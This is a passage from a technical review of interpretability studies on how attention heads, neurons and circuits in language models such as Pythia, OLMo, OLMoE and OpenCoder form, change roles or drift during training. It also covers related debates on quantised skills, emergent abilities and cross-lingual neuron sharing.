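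But a head that is inactive on random tokens may be active on ordinary text. Xu's other experiments show this for OLMoE's attention sinks as a group, since removing them still reduced next-token accuracy after they had developed a strong preference for the first token. The heads that faded have therefore stopped contributing to one test, but they may still have a function.

Xu saw no head stop being a sink once it had become one. The number of sinks grew from 7 to 63 in Pythia, from 11 to 202 in OLMo and from 4 to 176 in OLMoE. In all three models, sinks appeared first in the middle layers and never in the two lowest layers.

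Xu argues that sinks form later than induction heads in OLMo and OLMoE, the models trained on the newer dataset. This is clear in OLMo, where induction heads were in place by 23 billion tokens but only 7% of heads were sinks at 117 billion. In OLMoE, it depends on what share of heads counts as the milestone. A tenth of its heads were sinks by 41 billion tokens, the second public checkpoint, but the share did not reach half until 419 billion.

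Xu's contrast between a sudden rise in OLMo and gradual ones elsewhere is also doubtful, because OLMo's rise looks sudden only on a logarithmic scale. The share of sinks in OLMo rose from 7% to 70% between two neighbouring checkpoints, but these are 147 billion tokens apart, about half of Pythia's entire training. Pythia's share rose from 11% to 30% between 6 and 21 billion tokens, about three times as fast per token.

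### From copying to recognising a task

Some heads that lose the induction pattern take on a more abstract function. Given the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, fast:", a language model can work out that it should answer with opposites. A function-vector head carries information about which task the examples demonstrate. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, identify these heads by averaging a head's output over many prompts for one task. They then shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer shows the task, and insert the average output:

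score = P(correct answer with the inserted output) − P(correct answer without it)

In seven Pythia models, strong induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 (2 billion tokens), and function-vector heads appeared only at about step 16,000 (34 billion tokens). Many heads that finished with high function-vector scores had first been induction heads, some as strong as those that remained induction heads. Their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the opposite direction, since the final induction heads had low function-vector scores throughout training.

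This study traces backward from the top 2% of heads of each kind in the finished model, so it doesn't show how likely an early induction head is to become a function-vector head. Also, in a model with 128 heads, the top 2% is only two or three heads.

The new role matters for performance. In the models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads that weren't also function-vector heads harmed learning from examples about as little as removing random heads, but removing function-vector heads that weren't also induction heads harmed it much more. This doesn't necessarily contradict Olsson and colleagues, who measured the gap in loss between early and late tokens. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million weights, although the difference shrank as models got larger.

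The importance of induction heads also depends on how a model develops. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* studies models that start with few layers and repeatedly copy a block of them during training. One early induction head can therefore give rise to several heads in different layers. Removing the highest-ranked induction heads harmed in-context learning more in these models than in an ordinary model.

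Yin and Steinhardt consider two explanations for the change of role. Induction may be a simpler mechanism that helps a head develop the more effective function-vector mechanism and then disappears. Or the heads may perform both functions, and their induction scores fall only because they now also attend to other things. Yin and Steinhardt favour the first explanation because function-vector heads with low induction scores are important by themselves. But it doesn't explain the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. As a more direct test, they suggest removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop.

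Some of the heads that Xu classed as sinks might also be function-vector heads. Xu's texts are random tokens that demonstrate no task, so a head that recognises tasks might well attend to the first token in all of them. Neither study tests this, which would require comparing both scores for each head in the same training run.

### Heads that move into a supporting role

The two-layer transformer of Wang and colleagues shows a change of function in more detail. The complexity curves of its heads started out similar, which fits the theory in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) that all layers first learn the same word associations.

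Early on, most heads helped predict common short phrases. By step 50,000, some had become previous-token heads or induction heads. Others in the lower layer still helped predict phrases, but less directly. At step 8,500, head 7 of the lower layer helped predict one set of phrases by itself. By the end of training, removing it mainly made the model worse at predicting closing brackets, a function the head seems to share with head 5 of the upper layer.

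Wang and colleagues tested this connection by blocking only the lower heads' usual contribution to head 5. Late in training, this made the model worse at predicting the closing marks when brackets enclosed a quotation, as in ("…"), but hardly affected its predictions for simple brackets. The lower heads therefore seem to have moved from predicting phrases themselves to supplying information to a head above them, a change that would have looked like a loss in a test of only their original function.

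### Changing roles in factual recall

Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, followed the heads that OLMo-7B uses to recall facts. They tested 160 facts, such as "Canada has the capital city of Ottawa", drawn from ten categories. They examined 40 checkpoints between 20 billion and 838 billion training tokens, plus the finished model. For each predicted token, they worked backward from the output and kept the components whose contribution exceeded a threshold. This takes less computation than ablation, but it doesn't test what happens when a component is removed.

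They gave each head one of five roles. General heads contribute throughout the sentence, and entity heads mainly where the subject and answer appear. Relation heads contribute to the answers for one kind of fact, such as capitals, and single-fact heads only to particular answers. The rest are inactive. The number of active heads grew from 113 to 423 out of 1,024, and the roles differed greatly in stability:

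| Role at one checkpoint | Same role at the next | Most common new role |
|---|---|---|
| General | 95% | relation (4%) |
| Entity | 45% | general or relation (21% each) |
| Relation | 72% | general (11%) |
| Single-fact | 48% | inactive (29%) |
| Inactive | 96% | single-fact (3%) |

Hakimi and colleagues conclude that the model relies on general heads early in training and develops specialised ones later, with heads often changing roles. General heads seem to be stable, but the definitions probably exaggerate the changes among the others, because a tiny change in a head's contribution can change its role. A head counts as a relation head if it contributes to more than 10% of the answers for one kind of fact. With 17 facts of that kind and one-token answers, a head that contributes to two answers is a relation head, while a head that contributes to only one is a single-fact head.

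Hakimi and colleagues say that other reasonable thresholds give the same overall trends, but that doesn't show how much of the turnover is noise. One could estimate the noise by measuring the same checkpoint twice, with different facts of the same kinds.

They also stress that the single-fact heads at the last checkpoint before the finished model had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.2 with the final ones. But more than two thirds of training lies between that checkpoint, at 838 billion tokens, and the finished model, at 2,731 billion, so the low overlap doesn't show that roles change quickly.

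The model's feed-forward layers looked more stable. All 32 contributed to the answers throughout training, most in a general role. At around 150 billion tokens, when accuracy had passed 80%, many shifted to relation roles. Hakimi and colleagues caution that they used a threshold of 90% for feed-forward layers but 10% for heads, and that large units are more likely to look general. The thousands of neurons in a feed-forward layer could exchange roles without changing the role of the layer as a whole.

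## Neurons behind a stable skill

Two studies from late 2026 follow individual neurons through training, and their findings seem to conflict. Yao and colleagues found that most of the neurons behind subject-verb agreement keep that function after a model learns it. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, found that the neurons that respond to a piece of Python syntax keep changing until training ends.

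### The agreement circuit

Yao and colleagues tested pairs of sentence openings such as "The guard near the doctors" and "The guards near the doctors". A model passes a pair only if it assigns the correct verb a higher probability after both openings. At step 512, every model still favored singular verbs regardless of the subject, so it passed fewer than 2% of the pairs. By step 2,000 (1.4% of the way through training), Pythia 1B passed 99%, and the median for ten runs of Pythia 410M was 97%. By the end of training, these figures had fallen slightly to 95% and 92%.

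To find the neurons responsible, Yao and colleagues ranked all neurons by how much their activity at the subject seems to favour the correct verb. They estimated this by multiplying each neuron's activity by the slope of the agreement gap. They then counted how many of the top neurons it takes to score at least 50% on both necessity and sufficiency. They tested necessity by averaging the neurons' activity, and sufficiency by swapping in their activity from the other sentence of the pair. In the finished Pythia 1B, the average gap is 3.48, and changing the noun itself reverses it to −3.48. A group of neurons is therefore 50% necessary if averaging its activity cuts the gap to 1.74, and 50% sufficient if the swap brings the gap to zero.

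The last three columns of this table score the three main heads for agreement in Pythia 1B, giving the lower of each head's necessity and sufficiency:

| Step | Neurons needed | Also in the previous set | Layer 15, head 7 | Layer 15, head 2 | Layer 13, head 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | – | 49% | 31% | under 4% |
| 5,000 | 83 | 70 | 51% | 24% | 12% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 40 | 43% | 18% | 22% |
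| 18,000 | 21 | 21 | 25% | 15% | 41% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 20 | 9% | 14% | 55% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 29 | 4% | 14% | 67% |

The circuit shrank to 21 neurons by step 18,000, and 18 of these were still in the final set. Pythia 1B has so many neurons that two random sets of this size would almost never share even one. The set at step 18,000 predicts the final set with 86% precision, but its recall is 58% because 13 of the final 31 neurons were not yet in it. The set at step 2,000 was much less selective, and only 70 of its 555 neurons were still in the set at step 5,000.

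The heads changed more. At step 2,000, when Pythia 1B already passed 99% of the pairs, the head that would later carry most of the information played almost no role. The leading head also changed in six of the ten runs of Pythia 410M, and the top three heads changed in all ten. As with induction heads, the skill remained while the heads supporting it changed.

The set of neurons behind a skill can also change completely without the skill being lost. Two of the ten runs had sudden jumps in loss late in training. In one, the model's ability to make verbs agree survived the jump, but none of the 12 key neurons at step 50,000 were among the 30 at the end of training. The other run lost much of the ability and relearned it, and its two sets shared one neuron. In the eight runs without such jumps, nearly all the neurons in the smaller set were also in the larger one.

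### How a neuron comes to act through a different head

Any head in a higher layer can read what a neuron adds at its position in the text. To find out which head carries a neuron's effect, Yao and colleagues gave the neuron the activity it has for the other sentence and measured the shift in verb preference. They then repeated the swap while preventing one head from passing on the change:

effect through the head = effect of the swap − effect with the head blocked

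For instance, if a swap shifts the preference by 10%, but by only 4% when the head is blocked, then 6 of the 10 points went through that head.

They did this for the 32 top-ranked neurons at each of three positions in the sentence. Early in training, most of the neurons that feed a head acted through head 7 of layer 15. Later, many acted through both that head and head 7 of layer 13, and by the end they acted mostly through the layer 13 head. A neuron that detects plural nouns can therefore keep its function while a different head carries its effect to the verb. The neuron may not have to change, since the layer 13 head can learn to use the neuron's existing output.

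The move may have been useful because layer 15 is the last layer, so later neurons have little opportunity to use what a head there provides. But this can't be a general rule, because in the Pythia 410M runs where the leading head changed, the new one was in a lower layer three times, a higher layer twice and the same layer once.

In the fully trained Pythia 1B, Yao and colleagues reduced the main route to head 7 of layer 13 and 18 neurons. Ten of the neurons respond to plural subjects and stay near zero for singular nouns and other words. Of the other eight, in layers 14 and 15, three favour the correct verb and five oppose it. Removing those five widens the gap by 25%. Replacing the whole circuit's activity with its average cuts the gap from 3.48 to 0.76, a necessity of 78%. Swapping the activity moves the gap to −2.29, a sufficiency of 83%.

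The circuit also works on sentences from Wikipedia, but its sufficiency falls to 42% when an adverb comes just before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". Yao and colleagues chose some of the neurons by hand, and they don't consider the circuit complete.

### An algorithm that outlasts its heads

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues had earlier tested whether the method of solving a task persists when its components change. Their main example was sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the model should continue with "Mary". Pythia-160M solves this in three steps:

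1. Induction heads detect that "John" has occurred twice.
2. Other heads use this to steer attention away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads copy "Mary" to the output, while copy-suppression heads make "John" less likely.

The heads that carry out these steps change over training. Head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion training tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. In a related task, where the model must produce a year later than the one given, the main head for producing the next item in a sequence lost this function late in training, just as another head gained it.

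To test the algorithm separately, Tigges and colleagues identified the heads for each step again at every checkpoint. They then compared the damage from ablating these heads with the damage from ablating everything that could have contributed to that step. The heads generally accounted for more than 50% of the possible effect, and more than 70% at the last step, with no sharp drop when individual heads changed roles. Models with up to 2.8 billion weights gave similar results, with small differences in the types of heads involved.

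They ran this test only on the task with names. They also traced circuits for subject-verb agreement but did not test whether the algorithm persisted there. Yao and colleagues' results suggest that it broadly did, because neurons at the subject still detect its number and an attention head still carries this information to the verb.

### Carriers that keep changing

Neuroscientists speak of representational drift when the neurons that carry a piece of information change while the animal's behaviour stays the same. Wilam looked for an equivalent in OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code, at 35 checkpoints between 4 billion and 2 trillion training tokens. The study covers 169 Python constructs, such as the "for" loop, the list comprehension and the function "len".

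Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, explains how to score a neuron's response to a construct. The model reads 720 prompts that use the construct and 720 that contain the same word in another role, such as "for" inside a comment. Then

score = (average activity in the construct − average activity outside it) / ordinary spread

A neuron's ordinary spread is how much its activity varies on everyday code at similar positions. If a neuron averages 2.0 in real loops and 1.0 elsewhere, with an ordinary spread of 0.5, its score is (2.0 − 1.0) / 0.5 = 2. The construct's carrier neurons are the 5% with the highest scores, or 7,373 out of 147,456.

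Wilam generated all the prompts twice, with different surrounding code. At a trained checkpoint, about 84% of the carriers are the same in both versions, so a turnover of 16% is noise. Many of the studies of features and heads have no repeat measurement like this.

Performance settled early at positions where the grammar largely determines what comes next, such as the colon at the end of "for x in y:". Wilam followed the loss at such positions for 16 of the constructs, in 24 series of measurements. The loss fell in 15 series between 4 and 84 billion tokens, within the first 4% of training. After that, it was flat in 20, rose in four and fell in none. The model was still improving on its training data as a whole, so learning had stopped only at these positions.

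The carriers seem to have become more important over the same period. Removing a construct's current carriers raised the loss by more than removing random neurons did:

| Training tokens | Median extra loss in nats (95% interval) | Constructs where the carriers did more harm than all 320 random sets |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.14) | 2 of 16 |
| 84 billion | 0.25 (0.03 to 0.66) | 8 of 16 |
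| 2 trillion | 0.40 (0.10 to 0.70) | 8 of 16 |

An extra loss of 0.40 nats means the correct token's probability is typically two thirds of what it is with random neurons removed. The last two intervals overlap almost completely, so it is less certain that reliance kept growing after 84 billion tokens. The size of the effect depends on how the scores adjust for a neuron's ordinary activity. Using the same adjustment at all positions gives 0.73 nats at the end instead of 0.40.

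Meanwhile, the set of neurons carrying the skill kept changing. Between checkpoints 20,000 to 30,000 steps apart, turnover beyond the noise fell from 40% at 84 billion tokens to 30% near the end of training. The change was slowing but still about twice the noise level.

Of the 18 million times a carrier left a construct's set, 57% ended in a return to that set, compared with 17% for other neurons outside the set at the same moment. No earlier set ever reassembled as a whole. Wilam concludes from the return rates that each construct has a lasting pool of suitable neurons from which its current carriers come.

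The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Neurons that have just left the top 5% are often still close to it, and about a third are still in the top 10%. The comparison neurons only had to be outside the top 5%, so many had to rise much further to enter it. Most departures were too large to be measurement noise, but the neurons that left still had the advantage of starting closer.

### Could the analysis have missed a stable set?

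Before reading the data, Wilam predicted that most constructs would settle. A construct counts as settled if its set keeps about 70% of its carriers from one checkpoint to a later one, after an allowance for noise, and continues to do so until the end of training. None of the 169 constructs settled by this rule, but that result is informative only if the rule could have detected a construct that had settled.

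The original rule also had a flaw that made it date the settling of 12 constructs to the same late checkpoint. Few checkpoints remained after that one, so the comparison covered a shorter stretch of training, and sets closer in time naturally have more carriers in common. Wilam corrected the rule after seeing this, so the corrected version, which gave zero, wasn't fixed in advance.

To test the corrected rule, Wilam altered the real turnover measurements to look as if a construct had settled at a known point in training. Some of these artificial cases settled abruptly and others gradually, and all included realistic noise from other constructs. The rule found at least 99% of the abrupt cases at each of five points between 84 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, and at least 99% of the gradual cases at the points up to 500 billion tokens. It produced no false detections in 338 unaltered series.

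The zero result is therefore good evidence that no construct settled abruptly between 84 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, or gradually before about 500 billion. However, the rule found none of the gradual cases at 1 or 1.5 trillion tokens, because they were still settling when the record ended. Constructs could therefore have been settling slowly during the last three quarters of training, which would fit the continuing decline in turnover.

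### What the old carriers still do

By the end of training, only 14% of the neurons that carried the skill at 84 billion tokens still carried it. Removing all of the earlier neurons from the finished model raised the loss by a median of 0.14 nats more than removing random neurons. The interval runs from −0.01 to 0.42, so Wilam can't distinguish their effect from that of a random set. Removing them also raised the loss significantly less than removing the neurons that carried the skill at the end.

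For 4 of the 14 constructs with an old set to test, some of the old carriers were probably still serving their function, perhaps those that had stayed in the set of carriers or returned to it. Removing the old set for each of these four constructs did more harm than removing any of 320 random sets, which should happen by chance for one construct in 321.

A network can change its internal activity without changing its output. For example, halving a neuron's incoming weights and doubling its outgoing weight leaves its contribution the same. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analyses this in deep linear networks, which have several layers but no activation functions. When the weights drifted randomly among solutions that compute the same function, a decoder fitted to the original hidden activity quickly became inaccurate.

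Wilam considers movement among equivalent solutions the best-supported explanation for OpenCoder's drift, and training noise the probable source of that movement. But the weights moved less than they would have if each step were independent. With the common Adam family of optimisers, each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, so 25,000 independent steps would carry it about 158 (√25,000) times as far as one step. In the one layer Wilam measured, weights moved about 65% of this distance early in training and 30% late, so successive steps increasingly cancelled out. A theory of such drift in two-layer networks predicts that frequent inputs have more stable neurons, but Wilam found no such relationship for common constructs.

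### Neurons inside experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, neurons can change places within an expert while the expert's role looks stable from outside. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, scored neurons by the size of their contribution to the layer's output, including how heavily the model weights their expert. They followed OLMoE through 34 checkpoints and a second model, OpenMoE, through seven, always using the same texts. These are the rank correlations between checkpoints:

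| Checkpoints compared | Neurons | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, neighbouring (median) | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| OLMoE, first and last (mean) | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| OpenMoE, neighbouring (median) | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| OpenMoE, first and last (mean) | 0.45 | 0.53 |

Between neighbouring checkpoints, the order of the experts looks much more stable than the order of the neurons, but both change a great deal over all of training. In a selected group of OLMoE cases, two different text samples at the same checkpoint gave a correlation of about 0.84, so noise probably explains little of the fall to 0.34.

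Shifts in which experts the model uses do not explain all of the change. Zhou and colleagues identified 240 cases in OLMoE where the neurons had changed order even though at most 5% of the traffic had moved between experts. 209 of these cases met both conditions again on new text.

The degree of specialisation changed much less during pretraining than the set of specialised neurons did. For each kind of text, such as code or medicine, Zhou and colleagues selected the top 6.25% of neurons. At OLMoE's first checkpoint, two samples of the same kind of text shared 71% of these neurons, and samples of different kinds shared 21%. The gap stayed between 48 and 50 percentage points throughout pretraining. A researcher could therefore have predicted early how specialised OLMoE's neurons would be overall, but not reliably which ones would specialise in code.

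Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reach a more optimistic conclusion about OLMoE in *Deconstructing Pre-training*. They tested 906 facts and associations and ranked neurons by how much each one's output raised the probability of the correct answer. In OLMoE, the Jaccard overlap between the top 1% of neurons at neighbouring checkpoints rose to 44% by the end of training. In the dense OLMo-7B, it peaked at 10% and fell to 5%. Random sets of the same size would have an overlap of about 0.5%.

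Wang and colleagues describe OLMoE's top neurons as a stable core, but a Jaccard overlap of 44% means that 39% of them changed from one checkpoint to the next. Their result is compatible with the reordering that Zhou and colleagues found. The contrast with OLMo-7B may be due to OLMoE's mixture-of-experts design, but the two models also had different training data, and each was trained in a single run.

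### How much of the disagreement is in the definitions?

Yao and colleagues followed a few dozen neurons that affect the choice of verb, while Wilam followed thousands that respond strongly to a construct, whether or not the model uses them. The two studies also count change differently. Wilam's sets always have the same size, so as many neurons join as leave. Yao and colleagues' agreement set grew from 21 neurons to 41 between steps 18,000 and 50,000, which made it easier for the original 21 to stay in. In that period, 5% of the original neurons left, but 51% of the later set was new.

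Jaccard overlap counts both departures and arrivals. These figures start near step 20,000 in each model, and those for OpenCoder are approximate conversions of Wilam's median turnover, noise included:

| Model | Steps between checkpoints | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 32,000 | 0.48 |
| OpenCoder | 20,000–30,000 | 0.28 |
| Pythia 1B | 125,000 | 0.53 |
| OpenCoder | 50,000–100,000 | 0.18 |

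Counting both ways narrows the difference but doesn't remove it. The length of training doesn't explain it either. OpenCoder's record covers more than three times as many steps as Pythia's, but the table compares similar stretches.

The learning rate is also unlikely to be the main reason. OpenCoder's was constant, while Pythia's fell gradually to a tenth of its peak, which should reduce drift late in training. But at step 50,000, Pythia's learning rate was still about three quarters of its peak, and 20 of the 21 agreement neurons had stayed in the set. In a branch of OpenCoder's training with a falling learning rate, the carriers of all 169 constructs changed more slowly. But the training data changed at the same time, so Wilam can't attribute the slowdown to the learning rate. Training the same model on the same data with both schedules would separate the two causes.

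How the neurons were chosen probably explains more. Many neurons may respond to a "for" loop without affecting the next token, and nothing in training would keep those in place. A set of 21 important neurons would be 0.3% of Wilam's carriers, so it could stay fixed with almost no effect on the measured turnover. Wilam found similar rates of change in sets of 744 to 14,424 neurons, but even the smallest set is far larger than the agreement circuit.

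Two results suggest that this is not the whole explanation. If a small fixed core were mainly responsible for each construct, both the old and the current carriers should have included it, and removing either set should have done similar harm. Removing the old set usually did less. The top neurons of OLMo-7B also changed greatly, although Wang and colleagues chose them by their effect on the answer. But that set contained about 3,500 neurons and covered 12 kinds of facts and associations, so a small stable core could also have gone unnoticed in it.

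A direct comparison would apply both definitions to the same skill in the same model. This should be feasible because Wilam has already tried the Python prompts on Pythia-1.4B, where 166 of 188 constructs passed the initial check.

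## Whether learned features are discrete and reused, and what fixes them

What researchers count as one skill partly determines how much the neurons behind it seem to change. If a network learns in separate pieces, researchers can identify when it learned each piece and look for the components responsible for it, but if it learns gradually, the date they assign depends on the threshold they choose.

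### Skills as separate units

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that a network's knowledge comes in indivisible units, which they call quanta. A quantum could be a single fact or the ability to continue a sequence of numbers. Their hypothesis has three parts:

1. A network has either learned a quantum or it hasn't, and its performance depends on which ones it has learned.
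2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first.
3. The frequencies with which prediction needs the quanta follow a power law. The kth most common quantum is needed with a probability proportional to 1/k^(α+1).

The hypothesis is meant to explain why a model's loss falls smoothly as the model gets larger, even though some abilities appear suddenly. Suppose that a missing quantum always adds the same amount to the loss when a text needs it. After a network has learned the first n quanta, its excess loss is the sum over all the others:

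excess loss ∝ Σ 1/k^(α+1) for k > n, which is roughly proportional to 1/n^α

If every quantum takes up the same number of weights, n is proportional to the size of the model, so the excess loss also follows a power law in size. For Pythia models, Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent α of 0.083. A model with ten times as many weights would still have 83% of the smaller model's excess loss. The exponent for data is smaller, α/(α+1), because a network needs a certain number of examples of a quantum to learn it, and each further quantum is rarer than the last.

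They tested the argument on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to compute whether the number of 1s among three particular bits was odd or even. The frequencies of the subtasks followed a power law. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, but the drops came at different times, so the average loss fell smoothly.

The evidence from language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those whose gradients pointed in similar directions. Many groups made sense, including one for continuing number sequences. The theory predicts that group sizes should fall off with a slope of −1.08, and the measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. A slope of −1.24 implies an α of 0.24, about three times the measured value. The uncertainty covers values of α from 0.04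 to 0.44, so the test had little chance of contradicting the theory.

Predictions for most tokens also didn't improve in a single jump as models got larger. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting such a token takes several quanta, but that could explain almost any gradual curve. They acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation, and say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything is discrete.

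Later work has kept the units but changed the order in which networks learn them. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the original model underestimates how quickly loss falls with training time. The paper proposes a "Domino" model instead, in which networks learn skills one after another. If each skill takes about as long as the last, the number of learned skills grows in proportion to training time, and loss has the same scaling exponent for training time as for model size.

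Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, add that what a network already knows affects what it can learn next. They derive an approximate rule:

time to learn a unit ∝ (difficulty given what the network already knows) / (share of examples that need it)

Learning x⁸ directly might be hard for a network, but easier once it can square a number, because squaring three times gives the same result. In an artificial task with units that build on one another, the relative frequency of examples determined whether the network learned the part before the combined task. It learned the part first when examples of the combined task were only slightly more common, but when they were five times as common, it usually learned the combined task first, apparently by a direct shortcut.

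Minniti and colleagues also looked for such units in a transformer that learned to turn digits into English number names, such as 346 into "three hundred forty six". They found 13 candidates. Three made nearly all their progress before the first saved checkpoint, and the rest did so in separate bursts between about steps 250 and 1,500. The method didn't force the progress to come in bursts, but it required each example to use a unit either fully or not at all. Nobody has yet applied the method to a language model trained on ordinary text.

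### Sudden changes under a smooth curve

A smooth loss curve is poor evidence that learning is gradual. A network could learn 100 equally useful skills, each in an instant and at a different time, with each skill removing 1% of the loss that training will eventually remove. With 20 evenly spaced checkpoints, about five skills would appear between each pair, and the curve would look smooth.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, look for such changes by splitting the loss in two ways. They follow each example separately instead of averaging, and they divide the change in its loss among different directions in which the weights moved. For one direction b, the main part of the calculation is

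change in loss along b ≈ (slope of the loss along b) × (movement of the weights along b)

The second split is useful because one example may depend on several skills. In a model that learned to add three-digit numbers, grouping the examples by their ordinary loss curves separated them by digit position. Grouping them by their loss curves for single directions also revealed the skill of carrying.

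The groups make sense, which is better evidence for separate skills than the timing of the breakthroughs. Kangaslahti and colleagues define a breakthrough as the moment when a curve accelerates most. Every curve has such a moment, even a very gradual one, so the definition can date a sudden change but can't show that one happened.

### Gradual changes that look sudden

The opposite mistake is also easy to make. Suppose that an answer is ten tokens long, that errors on different tokens are independent, and that a test gives credit only if all ten are right:

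| Accuracy on each token | Complete answers correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

The model improves steadily on single tokens, but its test score barely rises until single-token accuracy reaches about 80%. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that this explains many reports of suddenly emerging abilities. They replotted such results with continuous measures and found mostly smooth improvement, as *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) recounts.

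Yao and colleagues' test of subject-verb agreement has a similar threshold, because a model passes only if it gets both sentences of a pair right. Pass rates rose suddenly, but the underlying preference may have shifted more gradually.

Scoring thresholds don't explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models on multiple-choice exams by the probability they gave each answer, not only by whether their top choice was right. The models still did no better than guessing until their general loss fell below a certain level. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), networks that differed only in their random seed were trained to add numbers and then tested on longer ones. Their results fell into separate clusters, with few in between, even on a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer. If larger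 models land in the better cluster more often, the average over many seeds can improve gradually even though a single run either gains the ability or doesn't.

A jump in performance can also follow a long period of gradual feature development inside the network. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes models that gradually developed internal features while still performing poorly, then suddenly mastered the whole task.

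The clearest case for gradual learning in language models comes from Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How Syntax Specialization Emerges in Language Models*. They used pairs such as "The author laughs loudly" and "The author laugh loudly", and recorded how a layer's activity differed between the correct and the incorrect sentence. Their index of specialisation is

index = (similarity of these differences within one grammatical rule) − (similarity between different rules)

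A high value means the layer responds in its own consistent way to violations of that rule. In a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, the index stayed near zero for the first 2 million training tokens and then rose steadily. The earliest signs of specialisation were for sentences with an omitted phrase, such as "She can play the violin, and he can too", and appeared mostly in the lower layers. Specialisation for agreement between a determiner and its noun, as in "this book", developed more slowly and peaked in the upper layers.

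This shows that the average changes gradually, but the index combines more than a thousand sentence pairs for each rule and all the neurons in a layer. Many small jumps at different times could produce the same curve. Duan and colleagues also describe a "critical period" of rapid specialisation that ends at about 16 million tokens, less than 1% of the training they studied. To decide between the two accounts, researchers would need frequent checkpoints, a continuous measure, and separate curves for single neurons and single sentences.

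### The comparison with cell fates

Researchers sometimes compare training a network to the development of an embryo. Stem cells go through a series of changes called cell-fate decisions, each of which narrows what a cell can become. The biologist Conrad Waddington pictured the cell as a ball rolling down a hillside whose valleys keep forking. A small push near a fork decides which valley the ball enters, and after that a small push makes little difference.

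This is a good description of some small networks, where tiny differences between nearly identical units grow until the units have separate roles. It fits language models less well. A mature cell normally keeps its type, while attention heads can change functions late in training and neurons can drift in and out of a role. A head may also do different work for different texts, whereas a cell has one type at a time. And a language model's loss doesn't settle on a series of plateaus, which would mark the forks.

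### Shared neurons in multilingual models

A feature is reused when the same response serves a new purpose, as when a neuron for houses in Spanish text also responds to houses in English. A unit can also be reused by taking on a different function, as when an induction head becomes a function-vector head. Only this second kind of reuse makes the unit's original label wrong.

*Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (Riemenschneider and Frank, 2025) studied the first kind of reuse in BLOOM, the multilingual model whose features Bayazit and colleagues had also followed. Riemenschneider and Frank chose 200 concepts, such as "house" and "earthquake", collected English sentences with and without each one, and machine-translated them into other languages. For each language, they scored every neuron by how well its activity picked out the sentences containing a concept, then compared the scores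 between languages.

At step 1,000, the neurons that detected a concept well in one language mostly differed from those that did so in another. By step 400,000, they overlapped much more, especially between languages with the same script. Over the same period, the language the model was reading became harder to identify from activity in the lower and middle layers. In the first layer of the smaller model, a simple classifier identified the language only 57% of the time at step 400,000.

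After the model had developed shared neurons, the researchers used only Spanish text to select neurons for a concept, then increased those neurons' activity. The model wrote coherent English about the concept, so the neurons weren't tied to Spanish words.

The increase in overlap probably has more than one cause. Early in training, few neurons detect any concept well, so their scores are mostly noise and will not match between languages. Comparing two sets of sentences in the same language would show how much of the low early overlap comes from noise. As with Bayazit and colleagues' features, the shared neurons may also have developed alongside the single-language ones, not from single-language neurons merging.

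Riemenschneider and Frank think a model shares neurons across languages because it has too little room to store each concept separately for every language. The main trends were the same in a version of BLOOM with nearly 13 times as many weights. If they are right, even the larger model must have lacked the room.

### The same unit in different tasks

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) points out that induction, previous-token and duplicate-token heads are obvious cases of reuse, because each does one specialised thing that helps with many tasks. How much sharing researchers find beyond these cases depends on the size of the parts they compare.

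Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared the circuits for six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five language models. They first built the circuits from whole attention heads and feed-forward layers. With these circuits, removing one task's circuit harmed a second task nearly as much as removing the second task's own circuit. The difference was 0.7 percentage points of accuracy with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another.

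When the parts of a circuit were individual neurons, removing a task's circuit hurt performance on that task much more than removing another task's circuit. But the circuits varied between examples of the same task. Typically, only about 4% of the neurons important for one example were also important for at least half of the others.

Much of the sharing in the first comparison is uninformative because the shared parts were mostly feed-forward layers, and two tasks can use the same layer without using any of the same neurons. The choice of method matters even more, since the two methods' circuits for the same task had a Jaccard overlap of 0.23, while one method's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. A study that used different methods at two checkpoints could easily mistake the difference between methods for a reorganisation of the network.

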